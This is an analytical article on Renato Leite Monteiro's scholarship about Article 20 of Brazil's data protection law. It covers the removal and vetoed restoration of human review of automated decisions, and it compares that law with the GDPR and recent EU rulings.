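# Renato Leite Monteiro on Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law and the removal of human review

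## Article 20 and how the requirement of human review was removed

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, or LGPD) is Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018. It governs how companies, public bodies and individuals may use information about identifiable people, and it gives those people rights against whoever uses it. Brazilian lawyers most often compare it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had come into application three months earlier. Article 20 of the LGPD covers decisions that a computer system makes without human intervention in the outcome, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A person affected by such a decision may ask for a review, which the first version of the article required a human being to carry out. A presidential act deleted this requirement in December 2018. Congress voted to restore it in 2019, but a different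 president vetoed the change.

Renato Leite Monteiro, a Brazilian data protection lawyer and scholar, has written about Article 20 both before and after the change. He took part in the discussions and drafting of the LGPD and co-founded Data Privacy Brasil, a research centre, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Renato Monteiro*, a profile page that lists him as a visiting policy fellow since October 2024. He was also a partner at the law firm Baptista Luz Advogados and taught at Mackenzie University and the Fundação Getúlio Vargas, according to *Renato Leite Monteiro*, a page on the site of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. His two main texts on the subject are a December 2018 paper for the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, and a 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo. Both concern the right to explanation, which is a right to intelligible information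 on the data, criteria and logic behind an automated decision. He was working at Twitter when he finished the thesis, and he served as the company's global head of privacy and global data protection officer. That work gave him an interest in the question, since social media companies constantly make automated decisions about their users and would have to explain them. He is now a vice president at e&, a telecommunications and technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, where he handles privacy, data protection and AI, according to two undated pages, Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Renato Leite Monteiro* and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Renato Leite Monteiro*.

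### What Article 20 gives

Under the LGPD, the data subject (*titular*) is the person the data is about, and the controller (*controlador*) is whoever decides how to process it. If a bank's scoring system turns down a loan application and no employee has any say in the result, the applicant is the data subject, the bank is the controller, and the refusal is a solely automated decision. The Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, publishes the current wording of Article 20 in its consolidated text of the law, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018). The article's first sentence entitles the applicant to request a review of the refusal.

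This right to review applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that affect the data subject's interests. The second condition is broad, because the article lists decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality, only as examples. The controller has to review a decision only if the data subject asks. Article 20 does not forbid solely automated decisions or require controllers to check them in advance.

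The article also gives little detail about what a review involves. It sets no deadline, though Article 19, on access to one's data, gives the controller fifteen days to produce a full statement. It does not specify what the reviewer must examine or whether the controller must suspend the decision during the review. Who would conduct the review was one of the few things the 2018 text had settled.

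Paragraph 1 (§1 in Brazilian statutes) also requires the controller to provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision whenever the data subject asks. However, the controller may protect its commercial and industrial secrets. The rejected applicant can therefore ask which criteria the bank's system applied, but the bank can respond that they are trade secrets.

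Under paragraph 2, if the controller withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the national data protection authority (ANPD) may audit the automated processing for discriminatory aspects. The word "may" means that the authority is not obliged to audit, and the paragraph mentions only discrimination, not plain error. It also does not entitle the applicant to see the audit's findings.

Article 4 exempts data processing from the law when it is done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes, and leaves it to separate legislation. Article 20 would therefore not cover a police force's use of facial recognition to find suspects.

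### Three words deleted, one paragraph added

In August 2018, the opening sentence of Article 20 granted review "by a natural person" (*por pessoa natural*), the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company or other legal entity. Under this wording, a controller could not answer a complaint about one algorithm by running another.

When President Michel Temer signed the law, he vetoed Articles 55 to 59, which set up the ANPD, so the law referred throughout to an authority that did not exist. He created the authority in the last week of his presidency through a provisional measure, a presidential act that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. He signed the Presidência da República's *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 27 de dezembro de 2018* (2018) on 27 December, and the official gazette published it the next day. Most of the measure concerns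 the new authority, but it also restates the opening sentence of Article 20 without the words "by a natural person". It leaves the article's two paragraphs on information and audit unchanged.

Claudio Nazareno and Guilherme Pinheiro, legislative consultants to the lower house, examined the measure for its members in February 2019. Nazareno and Pinheiro (2019) pointed out in *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 2018* that the data subject could still request a review, and that the measure had removed only the reference to a natural person. They noted a parallel deletion in Article 5, where the 2018 law had defined the *encarregado*, the contact person between a controller, the data subjects and the authority, as a natural person. Temer's measure struck out "natural", which allowed a company to do the job. The deletion in Article 20 was more consequential, because the alternative to a human reviewer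 there is a machine.

The measure also weakened the ANPD's role. Nazareno and Pinheiro compared the ANPD powers listed in the measure with those Temer had vetoed and found that the measure omitted the general power to conduct audits. The specific audit power in Article 20 remained because the measure did not change §2.

Letting the measure lapse would have restored the human reviewer but abolished the new authority, so Congress had to amend it instead. Members tabled 176 amendments, and those to Article 20 had different aims. Number 5, from Deputy Silvio Costa, would have written exceptions into the article, while number 17, from Deputy Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB), would have restored review by a natural person. Silva was also the rapporteur, the member who drafts the text on which the others vote.

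The bill that Congress passed restored the requirement of human review in a softer form. It kept Temer's version of the opening sentence and put the duty in a new §3. This said that the review "must" be done by a natural person, in line with rules to be issued by the ANPD, which would take into account the controller's nature and size or its volume of data processing. The 2018 text had made no such allowance, so a two-person start-up and a national bank had to provide the same human review. Under §3 the ANPD could have required less of the start-up, but how much less is uncertain. The paragraph can be read as permitting outright exemptions, or as permitting only lighter procedures that still end with review by a person, and the ANPD never issued a regulation that settled the question.

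Moving the duty to its own paragraph had the side effect of letting the president veto it without also vetoing the right to review. A Brazilian president may veto a whole article, paragraph or item, but not single words. If Congress had put the three words back where they had been, the president could have removed them only by vetoing the sentence that contained the right to review.

President Jair Bolsonaro, who had succeeded Temer in January, signed the bill as Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019 but vetoed §3. According to the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), the Ministry of Economy, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Comptroller General's office and the Central Bank had all asked for the veto. In the message, Bolsonaro argued mainly that §3 would harm start-ups and the supply of credit.

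### The vote on the veto

Congress can override a veto only with an absolute majority in each chamber, which is 257 of the 513 deputies and 41 of the 81 senators. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote to keep the veto.

Bolsonaro had vetoed nine points of the bill. A civil society coalition asked Congress to reverse at least three of the vetoes, including the one on human review, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. On 24 September 2019 Congress considered eight of the nine, upholding three and rejecting five, according to *Congresso aprecia vetos à legislação de proteção de dados pessoais* (2019) by Serpro, the federal government's data processing company. The restored provisions included the law's heaviest sanctions, which let the ANPD suspend a repeat offender's database or prohibit its data processing altogether,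 so Congress was willing to overrule the president on data protection. It postponed the veto on human review to the following day but did not reach it until 2 October.

The official transcript of that sitting, Congresso Nacional's *18ª Sessão Conjunta* (2019), shows how much the result depended on attendance. Davi Alcolumbre, the senator in the chair, was trying to clear a long agenda and asked parties to give up their requests for separate votes. Silva refused on behalf of the PCdoB, so the veto on human review was voted on separately. In these votes, "yes" keeps the veto and "no" rejects it. The government, Bolsonaro's party (the PSL), the Democrats (DEM), the PSD, Novo and a few others called for "yes". The "no" side included the Workers' Party and the rest of the left, but also the centre-right PSDB, the Liberal Party and the Republicans. The deputies voted 163 to keep the veto and 261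 to reject it, four more than the override needed.

The Senate struggled to gather enough senators to vote. Seventy had registered as present, but many had gone back to their offices after spending the day on a pension reform, so Alcolumbre read out names and had staff telephone the party leaders. Podemos, Rede and Cidadania at first withheld their votes as obstruction, then voted "no" once the count reached the minimum for a valid vote. Opinion was meanwhile moving against the government. The MDB's leader switched from an announced "yes" to "no" after talking to other leaders, and the Democrats' leader released the party's senators to vote as they liked. Rodrigo Cunha, speaking for the PSDB, asked Alcolumbre to hold the vote open so that more senators could arrive and override the veto. Alcolumbre allowed ten more minutes and closed the vote after some further speeches.

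Senators voted 40 to 15 to reject the veto, one short of the 41 votes needed to override it, so the veto stood. Fifteen of the seventy senators registered as present are missing from the tally.

Across the two chambers, 301 of the 479 members who voted for or against the veto wanted to overturn it and require human review. The outcome is therefore a weak guide to what Congress intended, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a considered decision that machines should review automated decisions. Still, the statute does not require a human reviewer, and a lawyer can fairly point out that Congress had the chance to reverse the veto and did not.

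### The text that remained

Since then, Article 20 has consisted of the opening sentence Temer introduced in December 2018, the two original paragraphs on information and audit, and a §3 that appears in the Câmara dos Deputados text only as a number followed by the word "vetoed". On the evening of the vote, Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) said that another machine could now carry out the review. Article 20 neither provides for this nor rules it out, because it no longer specifies a reviewer.

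The requirement of human review never took effect. Temer's measure had also postponed the law's main provisions by six months, and they came into force only in September 2020, nearly two years after he deleted the three words. No data subject ever requested a review under the August 2018 version, and no controller ever had to provide a human reviewer under it, so there is no Brazilian record under the LGPD of what mandatory human review would have cost or how many decisions it would have changed. The authority outlasted these disputes, and a law of February 2026 confirmed its conversion from a National Authority into a National Agency with the same initials.

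The order of these changes matters for reading Monteiro, because he wrote one of his two main texts before them and the other after. The Igarapé paper, dated December 2018, describes the law as it stood before the provisional measure. Its reference to a right to review by a human being was accurate, but the measure changed the law later that month. On page 188 of the thesis, Monteiro mistakenly writes that Temer, too, vetoed §3. Temer removed the words "by a natural person" by provisional measure, and Congress did not draft §3 until 2019, after Temer had left office. The articles Temer vetoed, in August 2018, were the ones that created the authority.

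## Monteiro's claim that Brazilian law gives wider rights than European law

The LGPD took much of its inspiration from the GDPR, but Monteiro (2018), in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, argued that the Brazilian law lets people demand explanations and reviews of automated decisions in more situations than the European law does. In *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação*, Monteiro (2021) kept this as his hypothesis, but he compared the two laws more closely and found the Brazilian rules wider on some points and narrower on others.

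### The mortgage applicant

The 2018 paper opens with someone applying to a bank for a mortgage on a first apartment. The manager types the applicant's taxpayer number into a computer, which fills in the rest of the form. The manager then adds the price, deposit and repayment period, and the system returns an interest rate far above the one on the bank's billboards, so high that the applicant cannot afford the apartment. The applicant has no debts, has always paid bills on time and earns enough for a normal instalment, so they ask why the rate is so high. The manager can only answer that the system calculates it and that bank staff have no influence over it.

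Monteiro counts this as a solely automated decision because the manager only passes on the result. He argues that the applicant needs two rights. With a right to explanation, the applicant could find out which data and criteria the system used to set the rate. With a right to review, they could have the bank look at the rate again, though it might not lower it. Monteiro thinks the second right depends on the first, since nobody can contest a decision without understanding how the system made it. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank's file contains another person's debt can ask the bank to remove it and recalculate the rate.

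### From consumer law to every sector

Monteiro traces these rights to consumer law older than the LGPD, starting with the Consumer Defence Code of 1990. Article 43 of the code gives consumers access to the information that databases hold on them and to its sources, and lets them correct errors. Article 46 frees consumers from a contract if they had no chance to learn its content beforehand or if its drafting makes it hard to understand. Monteiro infers that when an algorithm gives rise to a contractual obligation, the consumer may ask how it did so, including which criteria it applied and how it weighted them. This inference is weak because Article 46 concerns what a contract says, and a borrower can understand an interest rate without knowing why the lender chose it. The inference also does not cover the mortgage applicant, who never signs a contract.

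The credit-records law of 2011 (Lei do Cadastro Positivo), which regulates databases of people's payment histories, gives him firmer support. Under its Article 5, consumers may learn the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis, subject to business secrecy, and may ask the business that consulted the database to review a solely automated decision. They also have the right to advance notice of how the database will use their data and the right to have that use limited to the original purpose. Monteiro calls these four rights the backbone of the right to explanation in consumer relations. He describes the review as review by a person, although the provision he quotes does not specify who conducts it.

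The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, then had to apply these rules to credit scores. Monteiro cites an estimate by the legal scholar Danilo Doneda of about 250,000 lawsuits on scoring in 2016, some 80,000 of them in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. The central legal question was whether a score is a database, which would require the consumer's consent. Consumer groups argued that it is, while the Central Bank and financial companies argued that it is only a method of calculating risk. In August 2014 the court held a public hearing on the question, the first in its history, and in November it sided with the financial companies. But it also required firms to tell consumers, on request, which personal information they had weighed and where it came from. Firms could owe damages if they used sensitive or excessive information, or if they wrongly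 refused credit because of incorrect or outdated data.

In 2015 the court condensed this into Súmula 550, a short statement of its settled position. Under it, credit scoring does not need the consumer's consent, but the consumer may ask for clarification about the personal information weighed and the sources of the data. In 2016 the court added that anyone who sues to obtain the records behind a score must show that they first asked the scoring company for the data and that a lender refused them credit because of the score.

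These rulings do not give the mortgage applicant enough to support Monteiro's argument. Súmula 550 covers the data and their sources but does not mention the formula that combines the data. The 2016 condition could also exclude the applicant, because the bank offered the loan at a price the applicant could not pay rather than refusing it. Monteiro became more cautious about this case law. In 2018 he wrote that the consumer rights protected by the court included the right to explanation, but in the thesis he wrote only that they closely resembled a possible right to explanation.

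Monteiro also cites a broader reading by Rafael Zanatta, who argued in a 2017 study that the 2014 ruling was really about algorithms and transparency, and that courts could apply it outside credit. Monteiro still considered the older law inadequate because it covered only credit. A job candidate rejected by screening software, or a patient whose insurer set a premium from genetic data, could not use that law. The LGPD extended the same kind of rights to every sector, public and private, and he argues that courts should interpret it in line with the credit-score rulings. He overstates the change when he says that nobody in his opening examples could have demanded an explanation under the earlier law. This is plausible for the job candidate and the patient, but the mortgage applicant was seeking credit, where he says the right already existed.

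The 2018 paper concludes that the LGPD gives data subjects four entitlements:

1. They can find out what types of data, and which of their own personal data, feed the algorithm.
2. If the system builds or uses a behavioural profile, their access may extend to the anonymised data that enriched it.
3. They can obtain an explanation of the criteria behind the decision, subject to trade secrets, which someone must assess case by case.
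4. If the decision affects their interests, which Monteiro presumes for behavioural profiles, they can have a natural person review it, and the reviewer must state the criteria used.

Only the fourth depended on the words that Temer's provisional measure deleted.

### Article 20 compared with Article 22

The nearest European equivalent of Article 20 is Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2018 Monteiro called the Brazilian protections substantially wider, mainly because the GDPR did not cover anonymised data and limited the right to object when a controller relied on a contract or explicit consent. The comparison in his thesis is broader and less one-sided.

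European law gives people more protection in the most basic respect. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects, and Monteiro follows the EU's data protection authorities in reading this as a general prohibition. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Article 20 contains no such prohibition, although Monteiro classifies it as a right to object. A Brazilian bank can therefore automate its mortgage rates without having to justify doing so, whereas a European bank must meet one of the exceptions.

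Those exceptions are broad, and a bank could plausibly rely on the one for contracts. But a European whose case falls under the contract or consent exception can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The thesis makes this clear, but the 2018 paper mentions these safeguards without connecting them to the exceptions, which makes European law look weaker than it was.

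The laws also differ on legal bases, the grounds on which a controller may process personal data. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions only on the three grounds just described, while the LGPD allows them on any of its ordinary grounds. Monteiro points out that the Brazilian right to review applies whichever ground the controller uses. The right is therefore wider than the European one, but controllers in Brazil also have more grounds for automating decisions.

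Brazilian law clearly covers decisions with a wider range of effects. Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU authorities' guidelines give examples such as the loss of a social benefit, a refusal of credit or a rejection by a university. Article 20 requires only that the decision affect the person's "interests". Monteiro cites Hosni and Martins, who argue that a threat to someone's rights is enough and that people can therefore act before any harm occurs. The mortgage applicant would probably qualify under either law. The difference matters more for another of his 2018 examples, the selection of posts in a social media feed. This plainly affects a user's interests but seldom has an effect comparable to being refused a loan.

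The GDPR is stricter about when controllers must provide information. It requires them to disclose solely automated decision-making, and the logic involved, when they collect a person's data. In Brazil the data subject has to ask for it. Souza, Perrone and Magrani, Brazilian scholars whom Monteiro cites, argue that the LGPD's general principle of transparency requires controllers to provide the information without being asked, but no article of the LGPD imposes this duty as explicitly as the GDPR does.

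Monteiro's most ambitious point concerns anonymised data, which can no longer be linked to an individual and which data protection laws normally do not cover. Article 12 of the LGPD provides that data used to form a particular person's behavioural profile may count as personal data, "if identified". Suppose the bank buys anonymised default rates for each neighbourhood and uses them to set the applicant's interest rate. On the 2018 reading, the applicant could ask for those figures, because the bank knows whom it is profiling. This may add little to European law, because a statistic that a bank attaches to a named customer arguably becomes information about that customer, which the GDPR also covers.

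The thesis goes further by adopting the "consequentialist" approach of Bruno Bioni, with whom Monteiro founded Data Privacy Brasil. Under this approach, the law covers any data whose use significantly affects a person or group, even if nobody can link the data to an individual. The law's wording "if identified" is an obvious obstacle. Bioni reads it as referring to whoever feels the effects, and he cites a government draft of October 2015 that covered profiles of a person "even if not identified". That draft seems to count against him, because the final law says the opposite, which suggests that its drafters dropped the wider rule. Monteiro is also inconsistent, since he writes elsewhere in the thesis that anonymised profile data must refer to an identified person.

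### Whether a right to explanation exists

Neither Article 20 nor Article 22 contains the word "explanation", and some scholars conclude that there is no right to one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued this about the GDPR in 2017. As Monteiro summarises their argument, they distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision, and accept only a limited right to the first, which they call a right to information. Under that right, the mortgage applicant would learn that the bank considers income and payment history, but not why those factors produced such a high rate. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in Recital 71, part of a preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding. The three scholars also point to trade secrets, the difficulty of explaining technical systems intelligibly,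 and case law under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

Monteiro agrees with Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, who derive a right to explanation from the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information about the logic involved". He argues mainly from purpose, saying that the GDPR's right to contest decisions is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for them. He also treats the recital as evidence of what the legislators intended.

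He makes the same argument for Brazil, where he acknowledges uncertainty about whether the right exists in the full sense of the word. His survey of the Brazilian debate names no one who flatly denies it, and the doubts he reports are mostly about scope. Mulholland and Frajhof, for instance, write that both laws leave scholars to work out the right's limits. Monteiro replies that the LGPD has to be read as a whole, and that its principles of transparency and non-discrimination, its right of access and its right to review together imply a right to explanation. The Brazilian text helps him because it requires information on the criteria and procedures used "for the automated decision", which points more directly to an individual outcome than the GDPR's "logic involved". But a bank could still send every applicant the same list of criteria and say that it had complied, so Wachter and her co-authors'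 distinction matters in Brazil too.

### The later European rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since decided two credit cases that test both whether the right exists and whether Monteiro's comparison holds. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender rejected a woman's loan application after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It also maintained that its clients made the decisions. The referring German court saw a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain SCHUFA's score.

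The Court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision, "prohibited in principle", if lenders give it a determining role in granting credit, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). It left the German judges to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. The individual does not have to invoke the prohibition, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

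This confirms Monteiro's reading of Article 22 as a general prohibition, the point on which European law is stronger. But Brazil has a fair claim to have addressed scoring first. Article 20 expressly covers decisions that define a person's credit profile, and Súmula 550 had given consumers a right to information about their scores eight years earlier.

The second case is closer to the mortgage example. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that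 the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and a controller that claims trade secrecy must show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Monteiro was therefore right about the GDPR as it now stands, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were wrong. A European mortgage applicant can require the bank to explain how it used their data, and the bank might have to tell them what rate they would have got with a larger deposit or a different employment record. But the same ruling weakens his claim that Brazilian law goes further, because Europeans now have a binding account of what an explanation must contain. When he finished his thesis in 2021, he found few Brazilian precedents on the subject and little from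 the ANPD.

Neither ruling changes the difference in thresholds. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that whether a score has a significant enough effect under Article 22 depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it. Europeans therefore still have to show such an effect, so Monteiro's claim is strongest for decisions with milder consequences, such as the ordering of a social media feed.

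## Whether a person must still carry out the review

If the mortgage applicant in Monteiro's example asks the bank to review the interest rate, the bank could run the same data through the same software and send back the same rate a few seconds later. Since December 2018, Article 20 has not specified who must carry out the review, so the bank could argue that it has complied. In his thesis, Monteiro briefly discusses whether a person must still carry out the review, relying heavily on other authors. The underlying dispute is about cost, because the government opposed human review on economic grounds.

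### The cost of human review

In the veto message published by the Presidência da República, Bolsonaro rejected §3 as contrary to the public interest. He did not call it unconstitutional, although he raised that objection to another provision in the same message. He argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. He said the requirement would also interfere with credit risk analysis and new business models in finance. This would affect the quality of loan guarantees, the volume of lending and the price of credit, and through them inflation and monetary policy.

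There is a stronger case against requiring human review than the one Bolsonaro made. Once a lender has built a scoring system, each extra decision costs it almost nothing, but a human reviewer may need as long for a small loan as for a large one. A single review could use up the profit on a loan of a few hundred reais. The lender might then stop offering such loans or charge all its borrowers more, which would mostly hurt people who had been able to borrow only through cheap, automated lending.

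Article 20 is so broad that a start-up ranking posts or recommending products might have had to employ people to reconsider its rankings. In 2018, Monteiro considered this breadth a strength of the Brazilian law, but it also makes the government's objection more serious in Brazil than it would be in Europe, where the threshold is higher.

Still, the message contains no estimate of the cost, which would depend on how many people asked for a review. The evidence on that is mixed. Since July 2024 the ANPD has received about 400 complaints and 100 requests a month about data protection rights of all kinds, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026). That is very few for a country of more than 200 million people, although companies may receive many more requests than the authority does. But the wave of lawsuits over credit scoring suggests that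 many Brazilians contest credit decisions when they think they might win.

Bolsonaro also did not address the flexibility of §3, which would have let the ANPD adjust the duty to the company. According to the European Commission, the ANPD later adjusted a different duty in this way, exempting certain small companies and start-ups from appointing an *encarregado*, or contact person, unless their processing is high-risk. A similar rule for human review could have exempted a start-up that recommends recipes but not one that decides on loans. In July 2019, however, the ANPD had not yet begun work, and companies could not know how strict its rules would be.

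This flexibility is a weaker answer to the argument about credit, because big banks process a great deal of data. But the credit-records law of 2011 already let consumers ask for a review of solely automated decisions, so §3 would have added only the human reviewer. European banks that automated decisions on the basis of a contract or consent had also had to offer human intervention since May 2018, and Bolsonaro did not discuss their experience. His claim about inflation is the least convincing, because reviews on request would have to raise lenders' costs enough to move prices across the whole economy.

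Overall, the cost argument supports a narrower duty better than it supports having none. Bolsonaro, however, had no power to narrow it himself.

### Four readings of the amended article

Critics worry mainly that an automated review will repeat the original mistake. Alimonti, whom Monteiro quotes, doubts that the right to review is effective if the systems that caused the complaint also normally carry out the reviews, with the same possible biases and failures. The legal scholar P. R. Silva adds that automated review harms transparency and makes it harder to obtain a consistent explanation. But she also maintains that the amended law still allows human review and has lost only the detailed conditions for it.

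Alimonti's objection is convincing for the bank that reruns the same software. It is weaker against a bank that uses a second, independently built system, or that first corrects the applicant's data. P. R. Silva's point about transparency would still apply there, since the applicant would have to understand two systems instead of one.

Bioni and Mendes go further than either critic. They argue that the LGPD, read as a whole, still requires human intervention at some stage of the review, even though Article 20 no longer mentions it. Under this reading, a bank could let software sort the requests and correct obvious errors first, as long as a person took part before the review ended.

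Souza, Perrone and Magrani accept that the current wording does not require a human reviewer, but they argue that a review must be effective, meaning that it can lead to a different conclusion from the original decision. They therefore recommend human review as good practice where possible and relevant. A company that ignored this advice would not automatically break the law, whereas under Bioni and Mendes's reading it would.

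### What Monteiro himself concludes

Monteiro writes that the LGPD does not expressly guarantee review by a natural person, but does not forbid it either. He reports that most authors who have studied the question interpret the right to review broadly, because a narrow reading would remove the protection it offers, and that they consider this consistent with the law's principles and rationale. If Bioni and Mendes's interpretation prevails, he says, Brazilian law will move closer to European law on this point. He calls that "highly desirable" in view of a possible EU adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there freely.

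He sympathises with the broad reading but does not himself say that a controller must provide a human reviewer. This is a much weaker position than in the 2018 paper, which treated human review as one of the rights that the law plainly gave.

His claim about the majority of authors also needs qualifying. Of the four works he then cites on this point, only Bioni and Mendes's treats a human role as obligatory. Souza, Perrone and Magrani recommend one, P. R. Silva thinks it remains possible, and Alimonti questions whether the right works without it. All of them want the review to be more than a formality, so it is fair to say that they read the right broadly, but most of them do not hold that the law still requires a person.

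### Whether silence permits a machine

The bank has a respectable legal argument. Under the Brazilian Constitution, nobody has to do anything unless a law requires it, and no law now requires a person to review automated decisions in general. The history of the amendments also favours the bank, because Bioni and Mendes would in effect have judges restore part of what the president vetoed. A judge could reasonably refuse, even though most members of Congress who voted on the veto wanted to overturn it.

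But the article still grants a "review", and that word must have some meaning. If the same software processes the same data under the same rules, it will normally produce the same result, so the applicant only gets the decision repeated. Souza, Perrone and Magrani's test rules this out. In another passage that Monteiro quotes, they also argue that people cannot use the right effectively unless they can say how the controller should analyse their data and where the errors may be. On this view, the bank in the example has not carried out a review, because it never considered the applicant's objection.

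A company that wants to keep people out of the process entirely faces another difficulty. If a machine rejects a request for review, the rejection also looks like a solely automated decision that affects the applicant's interests. The applicant could then request a review of that rejection, and of the next one, until a person decided. A court could avoid this by holding that Article 20 allows only one review of each original decision, but the article's text contains no such limit. The problem partly supports Bioni and Mendes's view that a person has to be involved at some stage.

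Souza, Perrone and Magrani's position is nonetheless the easiest to defend on the law's current text. It allows a machine to carry out the review if it can take the objection into account and change the result, and it treats merely rerunning the decision as a breach. It also does not guarantee that the objection will succeed, which is consistent with Mulholland and Frajhof's point that the law entitles people to ask for a review, not to a different outcome.

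The ANPD, which has held a public consultation on Article 20, could adopt this test in its rules. It is less certain whether it could also require a human reviewer, because the vetoed paragraph would have required it to regulate human review.

### Whether a person would do better

The case for a human reviewer depends on people catching errors that machines miss. In 2018 Monteiro wrote that human review would, in theory, remove elements that the algorithm should not have used, such as excessive or sensitive data, but he questioned whether a person's decision would be any less biased than a system's. He supported this doubt with a single reference and did not develop it, and he does not return to it when he discusses the veto in the thesis.

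His own mortgage example supports the doubt. The applicant dealt with a person, the bank manager, who could only read the rate from the screen. If the bank appointed that manager as its reviewer, it would satisfy the 2018 wording of Article 20, but the applicant would be no better off.

The EU authorities' guidelines, which Monteiro cites, are meant to prevent this by requiring a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who examines all the relevant data, including anything the data subject has added. In the 2018 paper, Monteiro counts a decision as fully automated even when a person carries out, communicates or verifies the system's conclusion. By that definition, a decision remains fully automated if the reviewer only checks that the software ran correctly.

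How much a reviewer with real authority could achieve depends on the type of error:

- **Wrong data.** If the applicant's file contains someone else's debt, the bank can delete the debt and rerun the software. A person may have to settle whose debt it is, but the new calculation does not need one.
- **Missing circumstances.** The applicant's income may have fallen last year only because of parental leave. A person can take this into account, whereas a scoring system can do so only if its designers anticipated it.
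- **Discrimination across a group.** A system may charge higher rates in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A reviewer with a single file would probably not notice, since the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

Human review is therefore most useful for unusual cases and least useful against systematic discrimination, which Monteiro in 2018 thought the right to review was meant to address. Reviewers could also introduce their own prejudices, or defer to the score because agreeing with it takes less work than overruling it. Monteiro's requirement that the reviewer disclose the criteria used offers some protection, because the applicant could then challenge the reviewer's reasons too.

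These limits weaken the case for human review as a general remedy, but a machine would not necessarily do better. A second system can miss the same problems as the first, particularly if the same company trained both on the same lending records. However, software can compare thousands of decisions at once, so it is better suited than an individual reviewer to finding discrimination across a group.

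### The European adequacy decision

Monteiro's practical argument for human review was that it would help Brazil obtain an adequacy decision. The European Commission adopted that decision on 26 January 2026, while Article 20 still did not specify who must carry out the review. The legal standard is protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which a country can provide without copying every European rule.

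The decision covers automated decision-making in one paragraph of its preamble, where the European Commission writes that the LGPD governs it in a way "similar" to Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission bases this comparison on the Brazilian principle of non-discrimination, the right to request a review, the right to information about criteria and procedures, and the ANPD's power to audit when a company invokes trade secrecy. It quotes the current text of Article 20 but does not mention that Europeans have a right to human intervention that Brazilians lack.

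The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also raised no concern about who carries out the review in its discussion of Article 20. In its opinion on the draft decision, the EDPB (2025) wrote that Article 20 "in substance mirrors" Article 22. This is hard to accept, since Article 20 contains neither the general prohibition in Article 22 nor its guarantee of human intervention. The EDPB did ask the Commission to monitor how Brazil applies trade secrecy to people's rights to information and access.

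The European Commission gives a better reason for treating the difference as minor. When a company collects a person's data in the EU, the company that makes decisions about that person typically has a direct relationship with them and is subject to the GDPR. If a Spanish bank sends customer data to a contractor in São Paulo and then refuses a customer a loan, the customer can still use Article 22 against the bank. The Commission's reasoning covers Europeans but not a Brazilian who asks a Brazilian bank for a loan.

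Monteiro called convergence desirable but never said adequacy depended on it, so the decision does not prove him wrong. It does, however, remove most of the external pressure he hoped would favour human review. The Commission must re-examine adequacy decisions at least every four years and could raise the matter then, but it would have to explain why a difference it passed over in 2026 had become important.

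### The AI bill

Bill 2338 of 2023, introduced by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil, may bring back human review. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

According to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), which Monteiro co-founded, the bill would give people rights to an explanation, to contest a decision, to request its review and to have a human review it when the AI system is one the bill classes as high-risk. For all other systems, the bill provides fewer rights, including the right to know that one is dealing with AI and protection against unlawful discrimination. It also preserves people's existing rights under the LGPD, so an automated decision outside the high-risk category would remain subject to Article 20, which does not specify who must carry out the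 review.

This design addresses the government's 2019 objection better than §3 did, because it bases the duty on the system's risk rather than on the kind of company that uses it. A start-up would have the duty only if its product was dangerous. The mortgage applicant would benefit only if the final list of high-risk systems includes those that set the price of credit.

Lawmakers have already cut back human review elsewhere in the bill. According to the newspaper Brasil de Fato, one redraft removed most protections for workers, including guaranteed human review of automated decisions that affect them. The same redraft kept a mechanism for adding systems to the high-risk list, so the right to human review could later cover more systems without a new law.

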